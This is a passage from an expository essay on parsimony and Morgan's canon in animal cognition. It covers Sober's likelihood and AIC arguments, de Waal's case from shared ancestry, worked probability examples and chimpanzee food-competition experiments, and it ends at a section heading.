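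Whether the likelihoods agree with parsimony depends on how often traits change. Suppose that on every branch of the tree a trait has a probability of 0.1 of changing, in either direction. The observed pattern has a probability of 0.081 if sparrows and pigeons are the closest pair, and 0.009 if sparrows and iguanas are, so the wings favour the more parsimonious tree by a factor of 9. If the probability of change is 0.5 on every branch, the pattern is equally probable on both trees, so the wings favour neither. Sober adds that if change is much more probable on some branches than on others, the pattern can even favour the less parsimonious tree. Critics often say that the method assumes that evolutionary change is rare. Sober replies that nobody has shown that it must, but he insists that it needs some assumption about how traits evolve.

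### De Waal's argument from shared ancestry

Cladistic parsimony can favour the higher explanation of an animal's behaviour. In August 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago. Binti Jua, a female gorilla, picked him up, patted his back and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists warned against assuming that she had acted from compassion. They suggested that she might have acted from a confused maternal instinct, since people had reared her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought this far-fetched, because she had her own infant on her back and was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla.

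De Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, observes that the traditional argument against crediting an ape with sympathy appeals to parsimony, because sympathy is considered too large an assumption. But he argues that humans and apes are so closely related that it is unparsimonious to assume a huge gap between their minds. If two closely related species act in the same way, "their underlying mental processes are probably the same, too". He coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to such similarities.

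This argument depends on how many evolutionary changes each hypothesis requires. Humans and chimpanzees both console others in distress. Suppose humans do so out of sympathy and some remote ancestor of both species did not console others at all. If chimpanzees also act from sympathy, sympathy could have evolved once, before the two lineages separated. If they console others through a different process, two processes had to evolve, one in each lineage. De Waal's hypothesis that chimpanzees also act from sympathy therefore requires fewer changes, and Sober agrees that it is more parsimonious in the cladistic sense.

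This advantage can disappear when the rival explanation relies on an old process. Suppose chimpanzees learn by association to console others, because consoling tends to restore calm, and the remote ancestor already had associative learning. Then no new process has to evolve in the chimpanzee lineage, and both hypotheses require only that sympathy evolve once, either before the human and chimpanzee lineages split or afterwards in the human lineage alone. Evolutionary parsimony is therefore a stronger argument against a lower explanation that invokes a special mechanism than against one that invokes ordinary learning.

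### How much human minds tell us about chimpanzees

De Waal concludes that the processes are probably the same. Sober doubts this step when he applies the law of likelihood. He draws a more modest conclusion, that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too.

A small calculation shows the difference. Call the trait T, and suppose that humans and chimpanzees each inherited the state of their last common ancestor, with or without T, with a probability of 0.9. Each lineage had a 0.1 chance of changing, independently of the other. These numbers are invented, and so is the first value for the ancestor, a probability of 0.3 that it had T. Before we learn anything about humans, the probability that chimpanzees have T is

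0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

The first product is the probability that the ancestor had T and passed it on, and the second is the probability that the ancestor lacked T and the chimpanzee lineage gained it. Now we learn that humans have T. Four histories are consistent with this, and the table gives the joint probability of each history and humans having T. The last column repeats the calculation with only a 0.01 probability that the ancestor had T.

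| Ancestor | Chimpanzees | Changes | If the ancestor's probability is 0.3 | If it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had T | have T | 0 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 | 0.0081 |
| had T | lack T | 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| lacked T | have T | 2 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007 | 0.0099 |
| lacked T | lack T | 1 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063 | 0.0891 |
| **Total** | | | **0.340** | **0.1080** |

To find the new probability that chimpanzees have T, we add the probabilities of the two histories in which they have it and divide by the total. When the ancestor's probability is 0.3, this gives 0.250 / 0.340, or about 0.74. Learning about humans has raised this probability from 0.34 to about 0.74, which justifies de Waal's "probably".

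When the ancestor's probability of having T is 0.01, the chimpanzees' probability starts at about 0.11 and rises only to 0.018 / 0.108, or about 0.17. The fact that humans have T still supports the hypothesis that chimpanzees have it, but it is far more probable that they don't. The most probable history by far is now that the human lineage alone acquired T. The history with no changes is still the most parsimonious, but it is slightly less probable than the history with two changes.

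The law of likelihood gives the strength of the support. If the probability that the ancestor had T is 0.3, humans are about 5.4 times as likely to have T if chimpanzees have it as if they lack it. If that probability is 0.01, the ratio is about 1.7. Both ratios are above 1, which is all that Sober's modest claim requires. With these rates of change, chimpanzees are more likely than not to have T only if the ancestor's probability of having it was above 0.1. So counting changes leaves out what matters most here, the probability that the ancestor had T.

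If gorillas, orang-utans and macaques all had T, it would be much more probable that the ancestor did too. But whether those species have sympathy or mindreading is just as disputed as whether chimpanzees do.

A similar problem affects inferences in the other direction, from a shared ability to its origin. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* (2022) discusses Kanzi, a bonobo who was tested on sentences whose meaning depends on word order. It takes the view that if apes and humans share a cognitive ability, we should start by assuming that they inherited it from a common ancestor, since evolution usually modifies existing features. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* (2026) describes how researchers have used the same kind of reasoning to ask whether the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees used tools. In the table, if both species have T, the probability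 that the ancestor had it is 97 per cent (0.243 / 0.250) in the first case and 45 per cent in the second. The assumption of common inheritance is therefore a good one for traits that the ancestor might well have had, but unreliable for traits that would have been very surprising in it.

The rates at which lineages gain and lose T also matter. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), the dominant view in comparative psychology is that similar cognitive capacities have evolved separately in different lineages under similar pressures. If that is right, gaining T may be much easier than losing it. Suppose a lineage without T has a 0.4 chance of gaining it, and the other numbers stay as in the first case. Chimpanzees then have T with a probability of 0.55 before we consider humans and about 0.65 afterwards. The initial probability is higher than in the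 first case, but considering humans raises it much less, because humans could easily have gained T independently.

Relatedness also matters. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022) describes a chimpanzee that stares at a snake, utters soft alarm calls and moves carefully out of its way. Some scientists would assume that the chimpanzee feels nothing unless somebody proves otherwise. The article accepts this starting point for a fruit fly but objects to it for our closest living relative. The calculation supports treating the two differently, because the fly's lineage separated from ours much earlier and each has had more time to change. If each lineage kept the ancestor's state with a probability of only 0.6, and the ancestor's probability of having T was again 0.3, learning that humans have T would raise the other species' probability by less than 0.02.

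De Waal also appeals to the apes' behavior, which is evidence separate from their ancestry. Suppose chimpanzees with sympathy are twice as likely to console a victim as chimpanzees without it. Observing them console a victim then doubles the odds that they have sympathy, which raises the probability from 0.74 to about 0.85 in the first case and from 0.17 to about 0.29 in the second. If associative learning would make consolation just as probable, the observation doesn't change the odds, and De Waal has to rely on ancestry alone.

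### Local claims about evidence

Dacey notes in *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016) that psychologists and philosophers make many seemingly incompatible claims about parsimony and have no systematic way to decide between them. Dacey addresses this by building on Sober's account and treating each claim as a local one about evidence. Calling an explanation more parsimonious then means that, given what we know about the species and the task, we have some reason to think it is better supported. Such claims may concern the number of processes, their energy demands, the structures they need or the inputs they work on.

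On this view, someone who prefers Plastic Caching because replaying memories uses more energy is making a claim about jays. The extra energy would matter if it were considerable and birds in that position tended not to evolve processes that use a lot of energy. Biologists could investigate both points. If neither held, the model's lower energy use would be no reason to believe it. Similarly, de Waal's count of changes amounts to a claim about the probability that the ancestor had sympathy and that each lineage kept it.

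Local claims can still conflict, as they did over the puffins. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons*, a talk given at a 2022 philosophy of science conference, proposes that anyone who invokes the canon should specify what they are counting and why having less of it is a reason to prefer an explanation in that context. One can then compare the conflicting claims by how well justified each is and how far the data leave the matter open. The proposal aims to preserve the canon's original spirit while dropping its default preference for lower explanations. The canon would then seem to add nothing to the ordinary weighing of evidence, since the choice would depend entirely on the justification for each claim.

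Evolutionary evidence can also support higher explanations by this standard. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) recommends using a lineage's known adaptations and ancestry to decide between explanations of its behaviour. The paper proposes this to correct the preference for simpler explanations, which appears to undervalue flexible behaviour as evidence of a complex mind.

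### Simplicity as a way of finding hypotheses

Voudouris accepts that simplicity should not decide which hypothesis to believe, but argues that it helps researchers think of hypotheses to test. He treats claims about cognitive simplicity as idealisations, assumptions that scientists adopt because they are useful, whether or not they are true. Economists, for example, reason about perfectly competitive markets, although no real market is perfectly competitive. A psychologist can likewise suppose that widespread processes are simpler, and look for an explanation that uses only those, without believing that they are more likely to be at work.

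New hypotheses are valuable because they are hard to think of. Researchers had studied episodic memory in food-storing birds for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published their associative alternative. In a common test of whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object, the experimenter puts a reward in an opaque container and then hides the container somewhere else. Dogs failed this test, but nobody proposed until years later that they might have been attending to the container because it was more conspicuous. In the 2025 survey of comparative psychologists, about half said that Morgan's canon, or the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, was useful for designing control experiments.

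Voudouris also argues for searching among simpler hypotheses in particular. Most measures of simplicity have a lower limit, such as a process that requires no learning, but no obvious upper one. Researchers starting from a given hypothesis therefore have a bounded range of simpler alternatives to search and an unbounded range of more complex ones. Conflict between measures helps here, because researchers who use different measures will consider different hypotheses. The puffin debate produced explanations in terms of play, nest-building and courtship display, each of which researchers could then test.

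These examples show that people who value simplicity have found good alternatives, but not that they found them faster than they would have by other means. If researchers look for lower rivals to every higher explanation but never for higher rivals to lower ones, lower explanations will face less competition, even if everyone judges the evidence fairly. Voudouris recommends using a variety of idealisations, and likeness to human behaviour could be one of them. It too has a limit, since no process can be more like a human one than an identical process. A psychologist with a satisfactory associative account of some behaviour could use this idealisation to look for a higher explanation that the account hasn't been tested against.

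## Is a lower explanation more probable before the evidence is in?

A researcher can look for lower explanations without thinking them more probable than higher ones. But the Conservative Canon requires researchers to accept the lower explanation when the data fit both. If both explanations make the data equally probable, the lower one can be more probable after the data are in only if it was more probable before. Sober looks for a reason to think it was, but finds none that would hold for animals in general.

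### Two apples in a basket

At first, probability theory seems to supply the reason by itself. Suppose that Fido the dog has a second-order mental state, such as a belief about what his owner Louise sees. On the usual assumption, he then has first-order states too, such as beliefs about bones. So "Fido has at least second-order intentionality" entails "Fido has at least first-order intentionality", but not the other way round. A claim can never be more probable than something it entails, which gives

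P(at least second-order) ≤ P(at least first-order)

The two are equal only if a creature with first-order states is certain to have second-order ones as well.

We can know that this inequality is true without studying animals, and no study of animals could overturn it. Sober compares it with the fact that a basket is never more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. Finding two apples doesn't refute this, because a basket with two apples also has at least one. Morgan, however, thought that evidence could sometimes justify crediting an animal with a higher faculty. If the canon were only this inequality, no observation could make the higher hypothesis more probable than the lower one, and his proviso about independent evidence would be pointless.

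Hypotheses are nested when one entails the other. Nested hypotheses are not rivals, since proving that Fido has second-order states would also prove that he has first-order ones. People who argue about Fido mostly agree that he has first-order states, such as beliefs about bones, but disagree about whether he has only those or second-order states too. These two hypotheses are exclusive, meaning they cannot both be true, just as the basket cannot contain both exactly one apple and exactly two. If a set of exclusive hypotheses covers every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 1, but the axioms of probability don't determine which hypothesis is more probable.

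The priors in this table are invented. Suppose an experiment then gives a result with a probability of 0.6 if Fido has second-order states and 0.1 if he doesn't.

| Highest order of Fido's mental states | Before the experiment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.72 |

Each figure in the last column is the prior times the probability of the result, divided by the total of 0.25. Of the nested claims, "at least first-order" remains more probable than "at least second-order", with the former rising from 0.8 to 0.92 and the latter from 0.3 to 0.72. But the order of the exclusive hypotheses reverses, as "first-order only" falls from 0.5 to 0.20 and "second-order too" rises from 0.3 to 0.72.

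Morgan wanted a default that evidence can displace. Sober therefore restates conservatism as a ranking of three mutually exclusive hypotheses by prior probability. Having no mental states is the most probable, having only first-order intentionality is less probable, and having second-order intentionality is the least probable. The priors in the table are coherent, but they violate this ranking because they make it less probable that Fido has no mental states (0.2) than that he has only first-order ones (0.5).

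Morgan did not need the part of the ordering that they violate. Steward points out that every level of his scale was mental, including instinct, which he very probably took to involve some consciousness. Some later writers would extend the canon to favour non-mental explanations over mental ones as well. Steward thinks that this would license far too much. Physiologists could in principle explain a commuter's leg movements by activity in the motor cortex, but that is no reason to deny that the commuter is going to work to earn money. The physiology explains the movements, while the intention explains the action, and people often dispute whether an animal's behaviour includes an action to explain.

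The comparison between "first-order only" and "second-order too" remains. Let p be the probability that Fido has at least first-order states, and q the probability that he has second-order states if he has first-order ones. Then

P(first-order only) = p × (1 − q)

P(second-order too) = p × q

so the lower hypothesis is more probable exactly when q is less than a half. In the table, q starts at 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. It could have been 0.6 without breaking any axiom, and then the higher hypothesis would have been more probable.

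The probability axioms do require sufficiently high orders of intentionality to be improbable. One can define infinitely many orders, and the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can add up to 1 only if they eventually become tiny. But the decline can start at any order, just as someone could reasonably expect a basket to contain exactly five apples rather than one. The axioms therefore don't determine whether a first-order explanation is more probable than a second-order one, which is the question in dispute.

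### What could justify a default

It might be reasonable to assume that a basket is probably empty, less likely to hold one apple, and even less likely to hold two. This could be because a shopkeeper has counted the apples in hundreds of similar baskets, or because we know that passers-by take apples. Sober asks for the same kind of support, from frequencies or a well-confirmed theory, for the claim that lower minds are more probable than higher ones.

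The ordering would be right if few organisms had second-order states, more had only first-order ones, and more still had none. But the canon is supposed to guide researchers before they know these frequencies. Researchers who knew them could use them instead of the canon. Sober also thinks that no theory justifies the ordering. He objects to adopting it as a basic postulate that needs no argument, borrowing Bertrand Russell's remark that this has "all the advantages of theft over honest toil".

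### Are higher processes rare?

Sara Shettleworth, a comparative psychologist, suggested in 2012 that the canon makes sense because it favours processes we already know are widespread among animals. Her examples were habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated stimulus, and classical conditioning, in which it learns that one event signals another. More sophisticated processes are probably much rarer. Fitzpatrick takes this to mean that lower explanations have a higher prior probability.

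But a lower process can be very common without making the higher hypothesis improbable. Suppose that 95 of 100 species learn by association and that 60 of those also reason about means and ends. Associative learning is then the more common process, yet a species picked at random is more likely to reason (60 in 100) than to learn only by association (35 in 100). Which hypothesis is more probable depends on q, the proportion of species with the lower process that also have the higher one.

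Shettleworth's point is stronger if it concerns which process produced a particular act, since an animal can't use a process it lacks. Suppose a species certainly forms associations but has only a 0.3 probability of being able to reason about means and ends. Then the prior probability that reasoning produced the act is at most 0.3. This is a good argument for the lower explanation, but it depends on the higher process being improbable in that species. If that probability were 0.9, knowing that the species forms associations would give the lower explanation no such advantage.

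Fitzpatrick also doubts that we know how much behaviour associative learning explains. He cites Meketa's charge of circularity and adds Gallistel's argument that traditional associative models can't account even for the standard conditioning experiments. If Gallistel is right, some of the best-known cases attributed to the lower process involve a more sophisticated one.

Peter Carruthers gave two reasons in 2008 for thinking that metacognition is rare: it requires an animal to have first-order reasoning already, and it is extremely demanding. The first reason establishes only the nested inequality, that no more species have metacognition than have first-order reasoning. This would be true even if nine in ten species with first-order reasoning also had metacognition. The second reason does bear on q, since a demanding capacity is less likely to evolve unless its benefits outweigh its demands.

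Fitzpatrick replies that research on animal metacognition is too new to show how widespread metacognition is, and that it might turn out to be common because it gives some peculiar advantage. Carruthers has given a reason to lower q, but we don't know by how much or from what starting point. That is weak support for concluding that the animals in the experiments lack metacognition, though Fitzpatrick's reply doesn't show that q is high either.

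### The same result from a monkey and a fly

Even if a capacity is known to be rare among animals, that does not settle the prior probability that a particular species has it. Fitzpatrick observes that Carruthers's argument loses its force for primates closely related to humans, because these primates are more likely than other animals to share a rare human capacity. The earlier calculation from common ancestry supports Fitzpatrick, provided that the common ancestor might well have had the capacity.

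Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 species have metacognition, and that 20 of the 1,000 are primates, including 8 of the 10 with metacognition. The prior is then 1 per cent for a random species, 40 per cent for a random primate species and 0.2 per cent for a random species of any other kind. Suppose also that a monkey and a fly both pass a test that an animal is six times as likely to pass if it has metacognition as if it doesn't. The probability of metacognition rises to 80 per cent for the monkey and about 1.2 per cent for the fly. It would be reasonable to accept the higher explanation for the monkey and reject it for the fly, given the same test result.

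Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge of this kind can favour a lower explanation. It may include the complexity of a species' nervous system, how the species lives, and what we know about its relatives. For example, he thinks metacognition is probably too demanding for the tiny brain of a fruit fly. But he sees this as a further objection to the Conservative Canon, because if the prior varies from species to species, a rule that favours the lower explanation in every species ignores information we have.

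Steward uses ants to show how much such background can help us choose between explanations. When attackers threaten a nest, worker ants sometimes carry the larvae to a safer place, and biologists have studied in detail how alarm pheromones, chemicals that ants release, guide this response. Someone could propose instead that the ants act out of love for the colony, but we don't need the canon to resist this proposal. Steward suggests that to attribute love to a creature, we would want to see distress when the loved one dies, comforting and touching, and a much more flexible response to threats than ants are capable of. Neurological evidence could count too. If there were no such reasons either way, Steward would remain agnostic about the ants.

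A defender might settle for the canon as a rule of thumb because q is low for most species. Perhaps it is, given how many species are more like flies than like apes. But researchers tend to argue about close relatives of ours or animals that have done something remarkably clever, and an average over the animal kingdom is least informative about those species.

### Morgan's argument from natural selection

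Morgan thought he had a theory to support the canon. Thomas points to the pages after the canon's first statement, which show that Morgan meant it to apply to a hierarchy of processes that had evolved by natural selection.

Morgan began with the problem that each of us knows only one mind directly. He imagined a chronometer that could reason but could not open other timepieces. Never having heard of falling weights, it would explain their moving hands by a mainspring like its own. If it could open them, it would find some works like its own, some similar but less finely made, and a kitchen clock with weights and a pendulum. It would decline to give an opinion about the kitchen clock's psychology. Morgan thought we are in a similar position. Other vertebrates have cerebral hemispheres that differ from ours mainly in mass and complexity, but insects have a different type of nervous system,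 and their mental states may be like ours or very different.

He then considered an objection. If we have to read animal minds with the human mind as our key, why not use the key without reservation? Morgan answered that this might be fair if it were not for evolution, and he distinguished three ways to measure an animal's mind against a human one:

- By the method of levels, each faculty has a fixed size, and an animal has the same faculties as a human up to some point on the scale. A dog is then just like a person without the higher faculties.
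- By the method of uniform reduction, an animal has every human faculty in the human proportions, but less of each.
- By the method of variation, each faculty may be larger or smaller than in humans. A dog might exceed us in the lowest faculty and fall short by different amounts in the others.

Natural selection develops the faculties that give a species a decisive advantage under its conditions of life. These conditions differ between species, so Morgan expected their minds to differ as the method of variation describes. He called this method "the least anthropomorphic, and therefore the most difficult", because nobody can work out a dog's faculties from their proportions in humans.

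On the method of variation, an animal may lack the highest faculty entirely. Some evolutionists objected that whatever exists in higher animals must already exist in rudimentary form in lower ones. Morgan replied that this follows only if higher faculties cannot evolve from lower ones, and he thought they could. An animal may therefore have the lower faculty before the higher one has evolved. He concluded that we must not assume the higher faculty without good reason, and he treated the canon as a restatement of that conclusion.

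The possibility that an animal lacks the higher faculty means only that q is less than 1, but the Conservative Canon needs q to be less than a half. The argument therefore justifies only withholding judgment about the higher faculty. The method of variation also applies to the lower faculty. If selection can enlarge or shrink any faculty, an animal's lower faculty may be too weak to produce the behaviour, and we should be as careful about assuming that it is strong enough as we are about assuming that the higher faculty is present.

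### Sober's two verdicts

Sober rejected Morgan's argument in a 1998 chapter called *Morgan's Canon*. According to Steward, Sober objected that even if higher faculties evolved from lower ones, the lower faculty need not be the more likely explanation of a given behaviour. The lower faculty may have atrophied as the higher one developed. Some animals would then no longer have the lower faculty, even though it could have produced their behaviour.

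Sober also questioned the scale itself. Morgan seems to have assumed that evolution always proceeds from simple to complex, and to have kept something of the old idea that every species has a rank. Ants lay chemical trails, and some plovers lure predators from the nest by pretending to have a broken wing. Sober saw no sense in asking which behavior is higher. Steward agrees that Morgan's assumptions were mistaken but thinks a rough ranking is possible without them. On this view, lower processes imply fewer other abilities in the animal, adapt less well when something unexpected happens, and apply to a narrower range of problems.

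In 2009, Sober still considered the evolutionary argument a failure. By 2025 he had co-written a paper that calls it good. In Clatterbuck and Sober's account, the argument rests on two things that Morgan believed: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage. Together these beliefs lead to the canon by a short route:

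1. The lower faculty is enough to produce the behaviour.
2. If the species had the higher faculty, it would have the lower one as well.
3. The higher faculty would then have added nothing useful to what the lower one already did.
4. A faculty that adds nothing useful does not evolve.
5. Therefore, the species does not have the higher faculty.

Unlike the bare appeal to descent, this argument explains why the canon favours lower faculties. A species never has the higher faculty without the lower, so the lower can make the higher unnecessary but not the other way round. The argument also supports denying that a species has the higher faculty, not just withholding judgment.

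Clatterbuck and Sober say their main goal is to identify where Morgan's argument for the canon belongs in his larger framework, not to defend the canon or the argument. Their praise is therefore compatible with thinking that one of his beliefs was false. The objection from atrophy is also still relevant, because if lower faculties can atrophy when higher ones develop, the second step fails.

### Does a higher faculty require the lower one?

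For orders of intentionality, it is hard to deny that a lower explanation is more probable before the evidence is in. To believe that Louise sees a bone, Fido must be able to represent both bones and seeing, and it is difficult to imagine how he could do that without first-order beliefs. Carruthers makes the same assumption about metacognition.

This is less clear on Morgan's own scale, where reason ranks above intelligence partly because reason evolved from intelligence. Descendants don't always need what their ancestors had. Whales, for example, descend from animals that walked on land, but they swim without legs. The argument works only if reason still depends on intelligence in the animals that have reason now, and the fact that one evolved from the other can't establish that.

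A different reading of Morgan might help. In *Morgan's Canon Revisited*, Allen-Hermanson (2005) reads Morgan's distinction between higher and lower faculties as suggesting an early concept of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if nothing can differ in the first without also differing in the second. If higher faculties supervene on lower processes, two animals with identical lower processes could not differ in their higher faculties, and a higher faculty would always have some lower basis.

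But the argument works only if the animal has the particular lower process that competes with the higher one to explain the behaviour, in a form strong enough to produce it. If Tony had understood the latch, his understanding would have depended on simpler processes such as perception and memory, but not necessarily on a habit of putting his head under that latch. Allen-Hermanson does not use supervenience to defend the canon, and concludes that neither the original canon nor its recent reinterpretations are useful for studying animal minds.

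### Does a new faculty need a new advantage?

Morgan's other belief is a strong form of adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains the traits organisms have. Selection can't favour a faculty that does nothing useful, but such a faculty might still arise as a by-product of a trait that selection did favour. For example, a species that evolved a larger memory to find stored food might acquire some other ability along with it.

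Even if by-products are rare, the step from "the lower faculty can produce this behaviour" to "the higher faculty would bring no new advantage" is doubtful. A higher faculty might produce the same behaviour sooner or more reliably. Tony took weeks to learn to open the gate, whereas a dog that understood latches might have managed it after one success. Both would end up opening it in the same way, but the faster learner could have a considerable advantage in the wild.

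The advantage could also lie elsewhere in the animal's life. A capacity that evolved because it helped animals deal with rivals might then be available for opening gates, even though association would have worked just as well. A psychologist who studied only gate-opening would find the capacity unnecessary and wrongly conclude that it had never evolved. So the argument has to cover everything the species does, although researchers usually apply the canon to one behaviour at a time.

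The next table uses invented numbers for a species that has the lower faculty. If the higher faculty would bring a new advantage somewhere in the species' life, the probability that it evolved is 0.8 rather than 1, because useful faculties don't always appear. If it would bring no new advantage, the probability is 0 on Morgan's view. The last column uses 0.1 instead, to allow for faculties that evolve as by-products.

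| What the lower faculty could do as well as the higher | Probability of a new advantage | Probability that the species has the higher faculty (Morgan's view) | The same, allowing for by-products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet studied | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| One behaviour | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Many behaviours | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Everything the species does | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Since the species has the lower faculty, the last two columns are values of q. Finding that the lower faculty is enough for one behaviour reduces q, so Morgan was right that this has some bearing on whether the species has the higher one. But with these numbers, q stays above a half, so the higher hypothesis remains more probable. The argument favours denying the higher faculty only when the lower one is enough across much of the species' life.

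The size of the reduction depends on how much the behaviour matters to the species. If understanding how things work would have helped dogs' ancestors mainly with tasks like Tony's, the reduction from his case would be large. But those ancestors had no gates to open, and the same understanding might have helped them hunt.

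## Can a higher explanation be the more parsimonious model?

Simplicity might be a reason to prefer a model even if it doesn't make the model more probable. Sober argues that simplicity helps us estimate how well a model will predict new observations. *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* develops this argument using model selection, which scores statistical models by how well they fit the data and how many adjustable parameters they have. With this method, an explanation that credits chimpanzees with beliefs about what others see can be simpler than one that doesn't.

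### Why a better fit can mean worse predictions

Suppose you heat a kettle to different temperatures, measure the pressure each time and plot the results. The points lie close to a straight line but not exactly on it, because neither the thermometer nor the pressure gauge is perfect. A curve with enough bends could pass through every point, but it would then fit both the measurement errors and the relationship between temperature and pressure. Since the errors would be different next time, the curve would probably predict new readings worse than the line would, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

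An adjustable parameter is a number in a model that is estimated from the data, such as the slope of a line. Adding a parameter to a model can't make its best fit worse, because setting the new parameter to zero gives back the simpler model. Fit alone therefore never gives a reason to prefer the simpler model.

In the early 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model M will predict by calculating

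score = log P(data | L(M)) − k

where L(M) is M with its parameters set to the values that make the data most probable, and k is the number of parameters. The logarithm is the natural one. It is negative for any probability below 1, so scores are usually negative too, and the model with the higher score is better. This is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, in the form that Sober uses. (Statisticians usually multiply it by −2, so that lower is better.) It estimates predictive accuracy, which is how well the model, once fitted to the old data, will predict new data from the same source. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, though it may be too high or too low in any one case.

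Sober illustrates the method with invented figures for lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people. The disease occurs in 50 smokers exposed to asbestos, 30 other smokers, 20 non-smokers exposed to asbestos, and 3 people with neither risk. The most complex model can match all four rates exactly because it has four parameters: a baseline risk, an amount that smoking adds, an amount that asbestos adds, and a further amount for having both. The simpler models set one or more of the added amounts to zero. Sober doesn't score these models, but the scores can be calculated from his figures. The table gives each model's fit relative to that of the most complex one.

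| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood relative to a perfect fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and asbestos, with an extra effect of both | 4 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Smoking and asbestos, effects simply added | 3 | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| Smoking only | 2 | −9.7 | −11.7 |
| Asbestos only | 2 | −19.9 | −21.9 |
| Neither | 1 | −26.9 | −27.9 |

The model that adds the two effects has the best score. Dropping the extra effect of both exposures removes a parameter and barely worsens the fit. Dropping asbestos as well removes another parameter, but the fit becomes so much worse that the score falls. Parsimony therefore matters here even when models differ in fit, because AIC determines how much worse a simpler model can fit and still score better.

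### Counting parameters instead of ranking processes

A model's AIC score does not depend on what its parameters stand for. "Smoking only" and "asbestos only" are equally simple, and neither cause can sensibly be called lower than the other. AIC also does not count causes as such. In Sober's example, an organism's chance of surviving to adulthood depends on many genes. If each favourable gene variant raises that chance by the same amount, the model needs only two parameters, a baseline and that amount, whether there are three genes or three hundred.

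Morgan's canon and the principle of conservatism concern the kind of process a model posits and ignore the number of parameters. If two models fit equally well, they favour the lower-order model even if it has fifty parameters and the higher-order one has two. Sober finds it hard to see how model selection could justify this, and he proposes a revised principle of conservatism. If one model uses n parameters for lower-order states, and another fits equally well using the same n plus m more for higher-order states, the first is better. But if a model with higher-order states fits equally well with fewer parameters overall, parsimony favours it.

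The revised principle keeps part of what Morgan wanted. If a model that uses only association already fits the record of how Tony the terrier learned to open the gate, adding a parameter for understanding latches would lower its score. But adding an unnecessary association to a model that already fits the record by understanding would also lower that model's score. The lower process therefore has an advantage only when the higher one is an addition to it. Sober thinks experiments with chimpanzees may provide a case where the higher process replaces several lower ones.

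### Competing for food

Brian Hare and colleagues introduced these experiments in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room, with their doors raised slightly so that each could look in and see the other looking. An experimenter put one piece of food in the open and another on the subordinate's side of an opaque barrier, where the dominant could not see it. Dominant chimpanzees usually take any food they can see. The subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than the visible one, but when the barrier was transparent they did not favour the piece behind it.

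A subordinate might have watched which way the dominant was heading and gone the other way. To rule this out, the experimenters gave subordinates a small head start and, on some trials, kept the dominant's door closed. They also tested whether dominants marked food as theirs by staring at it. When they hid food where only the dominant could see it, the subordinates chose at random.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, asked whether subordinates also take account of what a dominant has seen in the recent past. There were now two cloth barriers, and the experimenters always put a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of them. The subordinate watched everything, while the dominant's view varied:

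- In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door was closed while an experimenter hid the fruit. In the matching control it was ajar, and the subordinate could see the dominant watching.
- In the misinformed condition, the dominant saw where the fruit went, but then her door closed and an experimenter moved the fruit behind the other barrier. In the matching control, the dominant watched the move too.

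When the subordinate had to choose, she saw the same scene in all four conditions: two barriers, fruit on her side of one of them, and a closed door opposite. The dominant's door stayed closed until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, or for 30 seconds if she stayed where she was.

Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings of 16 trials each, 528 trials in all. In both comparisons, eight of the nine got more of the fruit when the dominant didn't know where it was, and the ninth did equally well either way. If each of the eight had been equally likely to differ in either direction, the chance of all eight differing in this direction would have been 1 in 256. The subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, so they probably hadn't learned a trick during the experiment. The misinformed condition also counts against the idea that a watching dominant merely frightened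 them, because the dominant watched the first hiding in both that condition and its control.

In another experiment, eight subordinates saw a dominant watch fruit being hidden. On half the trials, the experimenters then replaced her with a different dominant who had seen nothing. Seven subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well against both.

But when two pieces were hidden and the dominant had watched only one being hidden, the subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other. Hare and colleagues partly blame a tactic the dominants had developed. In 34 per cent of trials, the dominant followed the subordinate to whichever barrier she approached, so what the dominant had seen did not matter. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had predicted it. Hare and colleagues accept that nobody has yet devised a valid test with two hidden pieces.

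The barrier result is less secure. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. Their subordinates also ended up with more hidden food than visible food, but they did not reliably go for the hidden piece first. The order matters because once the dominant has taken the visible piece and left, a subordinate can pick up the other one without considering what anybody sees. Even the subordinates who tended to go for the hidden food first did not distinguish barriers that blocked the dominant's view from those that didn't. *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007) suggests that the layout of the cages may explain the conflicting results. Layout affects how intense the competition is, and chimpanzees may sometimes use strategies that don't depend on what others see.

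### Two models of the subordinate

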